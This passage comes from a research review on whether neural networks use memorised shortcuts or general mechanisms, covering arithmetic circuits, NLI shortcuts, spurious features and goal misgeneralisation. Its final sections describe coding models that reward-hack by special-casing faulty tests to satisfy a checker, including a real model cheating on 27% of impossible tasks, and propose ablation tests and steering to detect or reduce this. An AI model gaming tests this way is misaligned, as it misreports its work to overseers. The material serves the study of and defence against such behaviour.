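Answers with other combinations of digits gained much less, so the circuits seem fairly separate. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 70B, where 15% to 34% of answers changed as intended. Self-repair may explain some failures. The circuits are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%.

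To connect the two accounts, Baeumel and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons per circuit in each of ten layers. A neuron for results between 900 and 999 was in the hundreds circuit, which makes sense because those results all start with 9. A neuron for even results was in the units circuit. They describe this as a small exploratory check, and it doesn't cover every heuristic. For example, a heuristic for results between 150 and 180 depends on both the hundreds and the tens digits.

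Carrying is a bigger gap. Patching the units circuit from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231 changed the units to 7 + 5, which should carry a 1 and give 582, but the model's probability shifted mainly towards 572. Some other part of the network must handle carrying, and about 70% of sums of two random three-digit numbers involve a carry from the units or the tens. The digit circuits are therefore good evidence of organisation, but not yet a complete algorithm.

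Another candidate for the algorithm is a version of the Clock method from modular addition. A summary from IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes research by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark in which models use this method to add numbers represented as points on a helix. Position along the helix tracks the number's size, and the turns track repeating features such as the last digit. The method could be compatible with the digit circuits, since a cycle of length ten carries the same information as the last digit. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

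### Two paths to one sum

Baeumel and colleagues also cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, which found two parallel paths for addition. One estimates the size of the sum and the other works out its last digit exactly.

For 36 + 59, suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. The second path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which add up to a number ending in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. The first path's estimate can be rough, as long as it narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers that include the right answer.

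We can see how the paths combine by giving them invented strengths. Suppose that each path adds 6 to the logits of all the numbers it allows, and that the possible answers run from 0 to 199. The correct answer gets 12, while 28 other numbers satisfy one path and get 6. The probability of 95 is then

$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12} + 28e^{6} + 171} \approx 93\%$$

Without the last-digit path, all ten numbers in the window are equally likely, so the probability of 95 falls to about 10%. Without the size path, 95 and the 19 other numbers that end in 5 are tied as most likely, and the probability of 95 falls to about 5%.

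These paths complement each other, since neither can give a full answer alone. They form something close to an AND gate, whereas the lookup table and the algorithm in the earlier worked example formed an OR gate. The two paths also never favour different answers to an ordinary sum if both work correctly. Parallel paths in a model are therefore not enough to show that it has competing routes. The digit circuits also complement each other, because each supplies a different part of the answer.

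### Comparing quantities

Rough rules and an exact procedure can disagree when a model compares quantities in different units. A person asked whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer would probably convert one of them. A cruder method is to weigh two cues, the larger numeral and the larger unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven models on such questions. They measured how clear the correct answer is by a margin:

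$$\text{margin} = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the numerals, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using logarithms to base 10, the numerals contribute 1.96 to the margin and the units contribute −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

The models did well when the margin was large and much worse when it was near zero. This alone doesn't favour either method, because a model that converted units imprecisely would also struggle with nearly equal quantities. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer, using different sets of cues. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the cues explained these shares of the variation:

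| Cues used for the prediction | All pairs | Nearly equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both quantities converted to a common scale | 69% | 4% |
| Only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The crude cues closely predicted the model's preferences on the nearly equal pairs, where these cues usually point in opposite directions. If the errors came from imprecise conversion, they should fall on either side, and the cues should not predict them well. The predictions in the table assume a simple weighted sum of cues, but more flexible methods also favoured the crude cues on those pairs.

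Sasaki and colleagues then replaced the parts of the model's internal activity that best matched each set of quantities. Changing the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units steered the answers most reliably. Changing the converted quantities also worked better than chance, so the model may do some conversion too. They acknowledge that heuristics and exact computation "may coexist within the same LM" and that their methods cannot rule out exact computation.

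The nearly equal pairs come close to being conflict inputs, because weighing the crude cues can give a different answer from exact conversion. When the two answers differ and the model follows the cues, the heuristics govern its behaviour. The experiment used only ordinary numbers and units, so it did not test off-distribution inputs. It also covered only immediate answers. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to write out its reasoning often converted the units explicitly, although on easy questions it sometimes noted only that one quantity was clearly larger.

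### Removing rarely used weights

Some researchers have tried to separate memory from reasoning in the weights themselves, across many tasks at once. One approach uses the curvature of the loss. Suppose that we nudge a trained model's weights in some direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to them. The loss may hardly move, or it may rise steeply. Near a minimum, a nudge of size *δ* raises the loss by about

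$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\delta^2$$

where *c* is the curvature in that direction.

For a single memorised passage, loss curvature is high in the directions that store it, because a small change to the weights along them spoils the recall. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that these directions have low curvature when it is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for every text, because the model uses it for all of them, and another has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and 0 for the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.01. Low average curvature therefore indicates that the model uses a direction for few texts, and memorised passages should depend on many such directions.

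Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature directions from the feed-forward weights in three late layers of OLMo-2-7B. Before the edit, the model could recite almost all of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of them. On other kinds of task, it kept these shares of its original accuracy:

| Kind of task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
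| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from stored facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic was fairly specific. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, up to 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Factual recall declined most for rare facts. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78%, while accuracy on each country's largest city hardly changed.

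The model may have lost arithmetic because it had memorised many sums, or because precise calculation uses weights that the model uses for few other texts. Merullo and colleagues say that their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The edit would probably damage both a bag of narrow heuristics and an exact algorithm that the model used only for arithmetic. The table therefore ranks tasks by how much they depend on rarely used weights, but does not show that any one task has two mechanisms. Most of the tests were also standard benchmarks, which don't separate familiar from unfamiliar problems.

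The same researchers ran a better test of competing routes on an image classifier. They trained it with random labels on 10% of the photographs, so the memorised label usually conflicted with the picture. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 81.6% of those photographs and the true one for 10.5%. After the edit, the figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. The classifier had no chance to relearn the true labels, so it must already have had a route to them while memory governed its answers. Accuracy on new photographs also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. This case resembles the mislabelled pair in the modular addition example.

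### A direction for reasoning and recall

Instead of editing weights, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for something like a gate in the residual stream. They compared questions that need reasoning, such as school maths problems, with questions that need recall, such as the capital of a country. For one mixed benchmark, MMLU-Pro, they used GPT-4o to sort the questions. The direction is the difference between the average activity on the two sets,

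$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

measured at the last token of the question. To steer a model, they added a multiple of *r* to its activity, positive for reasoning questions and negative for recall.

The direction separated the two sets in all four models studied, across several subjects and languages. Steering Llama3-8B towards reasoning raised its accuracy on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro from 24.2% to 33.5%, and steering it towards recall raised its accuracy on the recall part from 41.1% to 48.3%. In some other cases, the gains were around one point or zero, even though the steering strength was tuned for each kind of question.

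These experiments mostly sort familiar questions into two kinds. A direction that separates maths from geography may affect which knowledge a model uses without determining which of two routes it takes to the same answer. Steering also corrected 21% of 184 questions that the model had got wrong and on which its activity was on the unexpected side. This is less impressive than it looks, because the model's initial score was zero by selection, and switching to a random alternative would fix about 11% of questions with ten options, the maximum in MMLU-Pro.

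The more relevant test compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, some of which may have leaked into the models' training data. GSM-Symbolic takes 100 GSM8K problems and changes details such as the numbers to make 50 new versions of each. Steering the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on the altered problems than on the originals. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had partly memorised GSM8K, since stored answers would help only with the originals.

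This suggests that there are two routes for one kind of problem, and the altered problems were at least less familiar. A stronger test would check whether a model steered towards recall often wrongly gives the original problem's answer to an altered version, which would clearly show that memory was governing. Hong and colleagues report only accuracy, which could also fall because the steering disrupted calculation and the original problems were easier.

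### Whether the direction survives training

If one direction controlled the balance between reasoning and recall, developers might measure it once and use it throughout later training, as the method DiRL does during reinforcement learning. To check whether the direction stays the same, Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K.

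The test used 200 reasoning questions and 200 factual ones, with similar length distributions. Before the extra training, a single direction separated the two types with 99.75% accuracy. Afterwards, a newly measured direction did about as well, but it differed from the old one. The average cosine between the old and new directions across the layers was 0.453, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. In one middle layer the cosine was only 0.17, or about 80 degrees.

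Nabi tested one small model on familiar kinds of question and found that two groups of questions remained easy to tell apart while the direction that separated them moved. A classifier that used only the words in the questions also sorted them with 96% accuracy, so the direction could reflect topic and vocabulary as much as any choice between reasoning and recall. Nabi did not intervene on the model, and the results don't show whether its use of memory changed. Still, anyone who relies on such a direction for monitoring or steering should measure it again after further training.

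### Planted memories

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, avoided having to compare different tasks by training models to memorise answers that conflict with the correct ones. In one task, the model added four numbers, but when certain pairs appeared, such as 91 and 497 in the last two positions, the training answer was a code to memorise instead of the sum. In the other, the prompt might imply that an eagle called Vicky is crimson, although Vicky had always been red in training. The model answers "red" if memory governs and "crimson" if inference from the prompt does.

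The researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch on these tasks and fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.2 model. They then looked for pairs of nearly identical inputs on which a model behaved differently. For example, it might give the sum for one problem and the memorised code after they swapped the first two numbers. Because the content stayed the same, the difference in activity is more likely to reflect the choice of route than the topic. They shifted the neurons that differed most and counted how often the behaviour changed as intended:

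| Model and task | From memory to the general answer | From the general answer to memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | 83.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-2, addition | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.2, colours | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.2, addition | 92.3% | 66.7% |

In many of the failures, the model gave neither answer. In Llama 3.2, for instance, steering addition towards memory produced the memorised code in two thirds of cases and neither the code nor the sum in the remaining third. Steering may therefore suppress one route more reliably than it activates the other.

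These are conflict inputs within a single task, and the model could give either answer. But the researchers planted the memories and chose stages of training at which both behaviours were common, so the routes were probably more evenly matched than usual. The intervention also doesn't show that the routes use separate neurons throughout, and the routes in *Reason to Rote* shared some neurons. To learn how often memory overrides calculation in ordinary pretrained models, researchers could look for sums whose wrong answers appear repeatedly in the training text and try the same steering on those.

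## Shortcuts and intended features in classifiers and game-playing agents

Ordinary classifiers and game-playing agents can learn a shortcut that nobody planted, because their training data contain a cue that correlates with the right answer. Developers may not discover that a network relies on the cue until the cue stops predicting the answer. A network that still follows the shortcut may also have learned the intended feature, but the shortcut has more influence on its output, or it may never have learned the intended feature. The remedy depends on which is true, because reweighting the network's features can help only if the intended one is present. Behaviour alone rarely shows which is true, so the most useful studies combine an off-distribution test with an analysis of the network's internals.

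### Word overlap and the HANS test

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. In both pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second, so a model that answers "implies" whenever this happens gets the first pair right and the second wrong. The second pair is therefore a conflict input.

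McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often this shortcut works in MNLI, a standard training set for the task. It gave the right answer in 2,158 of the 2,419 examples with full overlap, or 89%. About half of the 261 exceptions had a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation, without learning to compare who did what.

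The researchers then built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. Word overlap and two narrower versions of the same shortcut give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models with high scores on MNLI, including the early transformer BERT, were almost always right on the first half. On the second half they mostly scored below 10%. Models that found the sentences confusing and guessed should have scored near 50%, so scores this low suggest that a wrong rule governed their answers.

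BERT got every pair wrong when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet pretrained BERT had done well on earlier tests of matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. The relevant grammar was therefore probably available before fine-tuning, but HANS scores don't show whether fine-tuning had connected it to the decision about implication.

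### Equal scores on familiar sentences

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. They scored almost the same on new MNLI sentences but scattered widely on HANS:

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|
| New MNLI sentences | 83.6% | 84.8% |
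| HANS pairs on which word overlap misleads | 5% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% |

All the runs started from the same pretrained weights, so they had the same grammatical information. The difference between them must come from how they learned to use it during fine-tuning. The runs were reasonably consistent on the other main categories of HANS, so they were not unstable in general.

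Later work still finds this kind of shortcut, but a cue that predicts the label in the data need not affect a particular model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose shortcuts and kept those that predicted a label. They then rewrote real examples to remove each cue, and a second language model checked that the relation between the sentences stayed the same. They counted a classifier as relying on a cue if removing it shifted the prediction away from the label associated with that cue. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same sentences, relied on six. RoBERTa did not rely on the cues for contradiction that BERT used. In a separate test on review sentiment, the method found no cue that the models exploited, and debiasing against the candidate cues did not help.

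### The heuristic core

The scatter between runs could mean that BERT contains both a shortcut route and a grammatical route, and that chance determines which one controls its answers. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked for two such routes inside a single fine-tuned BERT. During training, its accuracy on MNLI levelled off early, while its accuracy on the difficult HANS pairs rose much later, a pattern that resembles grokking.

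They searched for subnetworks, sets of attention heads and feed-forward layers that reproduce the model's predictions when everything else is ablated. Twelve searches from different random starts, each removing half the components, found subnetworks that scored within 3 percentage points of the full model on MNLI but differed greatly on HANS. One scored 41.4% on swapped subjects and objects and 18.0% on sentences with "if", while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%, respectively. With 70% of components removed, nearly all the subnetworks followed the shortcuts completely and still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI.

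Those two subnetworks overlapped, even though the crossover between them looks like a double dissociation. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, whether or not it generalised, and random selection would almost never produce even one such head. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, as a word-overlap shortcut would require. All nine were in place before the model began to generalise.

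If these heads served only the shortcut, ablating them should leave a better model. For most of them, the opposite happened:

| Ablated from the full model | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Sentences with "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One head in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| That head and two others | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| One head in layer 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |

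Removing three of the shared heads barely affected performance on familiar sentences but destroyed the model's ability to handle swapped subjects and objects. The heads that compare grammatical roles seem to need the output of the heads that match words. This makes sense because a model can hardly check whether "the actor" has the same role in both sentences until it has found "actor" in both.

If two separate routes had been competing, the subnetworks that generalise should have few heads in common with those that don't. The number of components needed to reproduce the model's answers should also have fallen as the better route took over, as it does when a compact algorithm replaces a lookup table in grokking. Bhaskar and colleagues found that this number rose for the HANS sentences and stayed level for MNLI. The model apparently improved by adding heads to the shortcut rather than by switching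 away from it. In *Reason to Rote*, memory developed on top of the algorithm, so either kind of route can build on the other.

This does not rule out all competition. Ablating the head in layer 10 improved accuracy on sentences with "if" by 8 percentage points, so some later heads may push the model towards the shortcut's answer over the grammatical one. The searches also never removed a feed-forward layer, so they could not show whether separate routes run through those layers. The pattern held in RoBERTa and largely in GPT-2, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion weights or more may learn to generalise differently.

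### Two features in the last layer

Image classifiers provide clearer cases of an intended feature that is present and outvoted. Waterbirds is a set of pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and land birds mostly against land. Researchers call the bird the core feature and the background the spurious one. The last layer of a classifier adds up the features that earlier layers have extracted, which we can simplify to

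$$z = w_c\,c + w_s\,s$$

where *c* is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a land bird, *s* is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the classifier answers "waterbird" if *z* is positive. Suppose that *w*_c is 1 and *w*_s is 2. A waterbird on water gets 3, but a waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier calls it a land bird. The bird contributes to the score, but the background governs the answer.

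Researchers can then freeze every other layer and retrain the last one on a balanced set, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The background no longer helps predict the label, so *w*_s should shrink and the bird should determine the classification. Pavel Izmailov, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found that this retraining alone matched the best existing methods on several standard tests of spurious correlation.

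*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied why it works. In one of the paper's artificial tasks, each example was a list of +1s and −1s. The product of ten particular entries, the core feature, always gave the label. The product of four other entries, the spurious feature, agreed with the label 90% of the time. In a network with 100 hidden units, some units came to depend on the four spurious entries, and others later came to depend on the ten core entries. The spurious units remained even after the network had fully learned the core feature.

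Retraining the last layer improved the network's answers mainly by shrinking the weights from the spurious units. This suggests that the core feature already contributed to the answers but the spurious features outweighed it. If the improvement had come mainly from new weights on the core units, the core feature might have been present without contributing, because retraining a layer is much like training a probe and could create a connection to information the network had never used. Qiu and colleagues found the same separation in several image datasets.

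The networks learned the core feature because the shortcut sometimes failed. Even when the two features agreed 99% of the time, networks with an unlimited supply of fresh examples still learned the core one, though much more slowly. If the features always agree, nothing in the training data favours the core one.

These units are separate, unlike the shared heads in BERT. One likely reason is that the two features in the artificial task depend on different entries, just as a bird and its background occupy different parts of a picture, whereas in the sentence task, matching words is a step towards comparing their roles. A network may develop separate routes for two features when it can compute them independently, and use shared components when one feature helps to compute the other.

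### How much of the intended feature survives

Retraining the last layer does not always repair all the damage caused by a shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of this damage lies in each part of an image classifier. In one of their datasets, each photograph had a small handwritten digit in the corner. The digit was random in the clean version, but in the skewed version it matched the photograph's category in about 127 of every 128 images.

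The researchers fine-tuned four kinds of network on clean data and on skewed data. A small vision transformer misclassified 3.4% of clean test images after clean training and 17.5% after skewed training, so the shortcut added 14.1 percentage points of error. They then trained the last layer on clean data and the earlier layers on skewed data. Only 19% of the added error remained, giving an error rate of about 6%.

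Across the four kinds of network and three datasets, training only the last layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the added error. Most of the added error therefore arose because the last layer relied on the wrong features, even though the earlier layers still supplied useful ones. The remaining 12% to 33% came from the earlier layers, which had presumably lost or weakened some core features, so the same network can have both problems.

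These figures probably overstate how well core features survive in general, because the networks had already learned to recognise many objects from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, before they were trained on data containing the shortcut.

The shortcut was spread across the network. Early layers mostly picked up the spurious feature, and later layers mostly stopped using the core features. Where this happened also depended on the kind of shortcut. Networks picked up the digit in the corner fairly early, but when the shortcut was a link between hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, about 60% of the effect arose just before the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods that adjust particular layers need to suit the dataset and the type of network.

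### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues use "predictivity" for how reliable a feature is and "availability" for how easy it is to extract. Their networks relied too much on a feature that was less reliable but much larger in the input.

Early in training, a network learns larger features faster. Suppose a feature *f* is multiplied by a size *α* and then by a weight *w*, so that it contributes *wαf* to the output. A training step changes *w* in proportion to *α*, and that change affects the output in proportion to *α* again, so the contribution at first grows in proportion to *α*². If one feature is 64 times as large as another, its contribution starts out growing 64² = 4,096 times as fast. Once the network gets most answers right using the larger feature, little error remains from which to learn the other.

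One feature's early advantage over another does not always last. Networks without nonlinear units ended up relying on the two features roughly as an ideal classifier would. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a lasting bias towards the more available feature, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. The comparison with an ideal classifier matters because neither feature was perfectly reliable, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of the less reliable one.

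Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images that contained a coloured square and a coloured circle. When the circle was four times as large as the square, an image classifier relied too much on the circle's colour, even though the square's colour was a better predictor of the label. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a picture than the object does. Word overlap is both predictive and easy to use, since it is right for 89% of the MNLI examples to which it applies and requires no knowledge of grammar.

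The training procedure can also affect whether a network relies on the shortcut or the intended feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that networks learned colour before shape in images of handwritten digits where colour was a shortcut. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, while training on smaller batches weakened it. The paper's theory explains the effect of batch size, but it assumes that the network already has separate subnetworks for the two features. It may therefore not apply to a model like BERT, where the shortcut and the intended feature share heads.

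### Running past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The layout changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

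When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, though they still avoided obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities off-distribution but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. "Go right" is the same kind of shortcut as "turn right" in the rats' maze.

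Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further. The levels were already diverse in other ways, but the agents needed some in which going right and getting the coin required different actions.

The agents' two parts, an actor and a critic, had learned different shortcuts. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic had learned to value the wall at the end of a level. Its predictions were much higher near the end and highest when the character stood next to the wall, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. An actor with the same goal as the critic should have stayed beside the wall, but this actor had learned to go right, and the character went through the wall and kept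 going in all 114 cases where it got that far.

### Whether the agent represents the coin

The actor might still have represented the coin but given it too little weight. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found indirect evidence against this. They trained an agent with the coin at the right-hand end, then trained a second network, on levels where the coin could be anywhere, to decide at each step whether to let the agent act or call in an expert. One version of the second network received the screen image, and another received only the agent's internal activity.

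| Input to the second network | Expert called, coin present | Expert called, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Image on the screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's internal activity | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The version that received the image called the expert only when a coin was present. The other version tended to call the expert near ledges, whether or not a coin was present. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal activity did not represent the coin.

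That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the evidence supports. Coins often lay on ledges, so calling the expert there worked well, and training put little pressure on the second network to use information about the coin, even if it was available. A probe trained to detect the coin at each layer would be a more direct test. Langosco and colleagues also found that agents trained with a fixed coin missed a moved coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one. The coin therefore seems to have influenced their agents somewhat, although Trinh and colleagues may have trained an agent that it didn't influence at all.

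The comparison with image classifiers makes it more plausible that the CoinRun agent never learned to detect the coin. In Waterbirds, the background sometimes suggests the wrong label, so the network can lower its training loss by learning features of the bird. In CoinRun with a fixed coin, going right always reaches the coin, so an agent that cannot detect it earns just as much reward.

The answer also affects whether the agent's failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that developers could tune it to do the task quickly compared with training from scratch. An agent that had to learn to see coins before it could collect them might not meet this requirement, and its failure would then count as a lack of ability.

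One of Shah and colleagues' examples fits their definition better. An agent in a grid world earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Monsters were almost always present during its short training episodes, so shields were useful. In longer tests, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so it had clearly learned to do that. Its behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields only when there are monsters". Two competing mechanisms could produce this behaviour, but so could one imprecise rule.

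### Training on the levels that reveal the difference

Adding varied levels works only if there are enough of them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move a mouse through mazes, with a reward for reaching cheese that was nearly always in one corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels, compared with the 2% that was enough in CoinRun.

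Their alternative selects training levels by regret, which is how far the agent's score falls short of the best possible score on that level:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best possible score} - \text{agent's score}$$

Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores about 0.99 on average, so ordinary training can improve it only slightly. Its regret is 1 on the levels where the cheese is elsewhere and 0 on the rest, so choosing the levels with the highest regret trains it on the ones where it fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained to nearly the best average score can still pursue the wrong goal, whereas one that nearly minimises its worst-case regret cannot.

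In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods tested succeeded when 1% of the levels revealed the difference. Some failed when such levels were rarer, because a method that only replays levels already sampled cannot use one that never comes up. Regret is also hard to estimate. In a harder game with keys and chests, one method estimated it by treating the agent's own best past score as the best possible score. The agent rarely did well on the revealing levels, so the method underestimated regret on them and did worse than ordinary training. All these methods also need a simulator that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that remains correct in them.

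These experiments measured the agents' behaviour but did not test whether the old shortcut was still inside them. The networks that Qiu and colleagues trained kept their spurious units after learning the core feature, so a corrected agent could well keep an internal mechanism for going to the corner. One could test this by retraining a corrected agent on levels where the cheese is always in the corner, and comparing how quickly it returns to the shortcut with how quickly a new agent learns it.

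## Testing for a hidden route to misbehaviour

An agent may still contain its old shortcut after further training has corrected its behaviour. Similarly, a model may have a separate internal route for latent misbehaviour, which is unwanted behaviour that it is able and disposed to produce under some conditions but does not show in ordinary tests. Finding conditions that bring out the misbehaviour shows that the model can produce it. To learn whether it has its own route, researchers also have to intervene on the network.

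### A coding model and its checker

Suppose a model writes programs and an automatic checker accepts any program that passes a set of visible tests. The model may have learned to solve the stated problem. It may also have learned to satisfy the checker without solving the problem, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the listed answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. On most tasks, solving the problem is the easiest way to pass the tests, so a model that has learned only to satisfy the checker may write the same programs as one that has learned to solve problems.

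We can build a conflict task by putting a mistake in one of the tests. If the task is to sum a list of numbers, a faulty test might expect 6 for the list 2, 3. A correct program returns 5 and fails, while a program with a special case for that list passes. The instructions forbid special cases, so an honest model either submits correct code that fails or reports the faulty test. Several experiments on real models have used conflict inputs from ImpossibleBench, a published collection of such tasks.

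Another method is to keep the visible tests correct and score the program on hidden ones too. *SpecBench* (2026) did this for long coding projects. Stronger and weaker models both did very well on the visible tests, and the weaker ones fell behind only on the hidden ones. But a program can fail a hidden test because it is unfinished, so the gap reflects limited skill as well as reward hacking. A faulty visible test avoids this problem, because no program that does the task correctly can pass it.

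### Four conditions

Now suppose that researchers have found two candidate parts of the network. The solver part is active when the model works out a solution, and the checker part is active when it deals with the expected outputs. The researchers run the conflict tasks on the intact model, with each part ablated in turn, and with both ablated. The results depend on how the model is organised:

- With one route, a single procedure revises a program until the tests pass, and it needs both parts on every task.
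- With two independent routes, one works out a solution and the other copies the expected outputs into a program.
- With shared parts, the checker route takes the solver's program and adds a special case, much as the small transformers in *Reason to Rote* built their memory for wrong sums on top of the addition algorithm.

| Organisation | Intact | Solver part ablated | Checker part ablated | Both ablated |
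|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route | special case | no working program | no working program | no working program |
| Two independent routes | special case | special case | correct program | no working program |
| Two routes with shared parts | special case | no working program | correct program | no working program |

The intact model behaves the same way in every row, so we cannot tell from the conflict task alone how the model is organised. If it wrote correct programs instead, the checker route might be missing, or present but too weak to govern behaviour.

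The most informative result is that the model writes a correct program after the checker part is ablated. Ablation leaves no time for learning, as in the maze study where researchers numbed part of a rat's brain, so the model must already have been able to write the correct program. But the checker part may not write the special case itself. It could be a gate that controls whether the model adds one, or it could register that a test has failed, without which the model wouldn't add one. The researchers could check the second possibility by asking the model whether the tests passed. They could also patch the checker part's activity from a task whose faulty test expects 9 into one whose faulty test expects 6. If the new program returns 9, the part carries the answer. If patching only changes whether the model adds a special case, the part is more likely a gate.

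If the model still special-cases tests after researchers ablate the solver, this suggests that the two routes are independent, unless the ablation was incomplete or backup components took over. Researchers could check this using tasks with no visible tests, which only the solver can handle. If the model still solves those tasks, the ablation has not removed the solver.

If the model can't write a working program when either part is ablated, it may have only one route, both routes may need the ablated parts, or the ablation may have done general damage. Ablating random parts of the same size would show how much general damage to expect. If the model still writes accepted programs with both parts ablated, it has another way to write them that the researchers have not found.

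Ordinary tasks provide a useful second measurement. The interaction between the two ablations is the loss from removing both parts minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone:

$$I = \Delta_{\text{both}} - (\Delta_{\text{solver}} + \Delta_{\text{checker}})$$

With invented acceptance rates, the three cases might look like this:

| Organisation | Intact | Solver part ablated | Checker part ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
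|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One route | 95% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 85 − (75 + 65) = −55 |
| Two independent routes | 95% | 85% | 92% | 10% | 85 − (10 + 3) = 72 |
| Two routes with shared parts | 95% | 15% | 93% | 10% | 85 − (80 + 2) = 3 |

A large positive interaction means either part can make up for the loss of the other, and a large negative one means the model needs both. An interaction near zero is ambiguous, because a checker part that does nothing would give the same result. The conflict tasks resolve this, because ablating a part that does nothing would not turn a special case into a correct program.

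### Steering real models away from cheating

Experiments on real models have so far tested mainly the checker side. In Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, the model Qwen3.5-27B cheated on 27% of impossible coding tasks and solved 75% of the original versions. The researchers looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates sentences in which the model pursues a cheat from sentences in which it declines one. They then capped the activity along that direction:

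$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; p - \tau)\,v$$

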